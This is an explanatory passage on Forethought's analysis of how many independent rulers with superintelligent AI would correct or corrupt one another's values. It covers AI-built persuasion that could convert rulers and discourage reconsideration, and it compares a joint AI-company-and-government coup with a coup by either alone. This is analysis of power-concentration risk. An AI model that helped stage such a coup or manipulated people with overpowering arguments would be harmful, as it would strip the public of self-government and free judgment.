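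Forethought suggests that a "superreflector" could do this for every neglected view at once, by having AI build the strongest case for each known value system and invent millions of new ones. It guesses that between one person in ten and one in 10,000 would be a superreflector. Five independent rulers would have a 41 per cent chance of including one at the highest rate and a 0.05 per cent chance at the lowest. Forethought therefore thinks this benefit keeps growing as the number of rulers rises to about 10,000.

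Rulers can also persuade one another of bad ideas. A ruler who wanted to fill the galaxies with his religion could use AI to make the best case for it, and convert easily satisfied rulers who would otherwise have left most of their galaxies alone. Forethought warns elsewhere that some ideas may be so persuasive that people who merely consider them are likely to adopt them, and that some of these ideas could discourage people from ever reconsidering. A lone ruler could pick up such an idea from his AI or his subjects, but a second ruler with a superintelligence and his own cause would be especially persuasive.

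How well rulers correct each other depends on how much their views differ as well as on how many rulers there are. Suppose four people in five wrongly believe that digital minds cannot suffer. Five rulers chosen independently have a 67 per cent chance of including somebody who knows better. If the five share all their opinions, the chance is 20 per cent, the same as for one person. Forethought warns that a small but uniform group, such as a dictator and his close advisers or officials from one presidential administration, might hear as little disagreement as a lone dictator. It thinks a joint coup by an AI company and a government would be better in this respect than a coup by either alone, because the two groups would probably disagree about more things.
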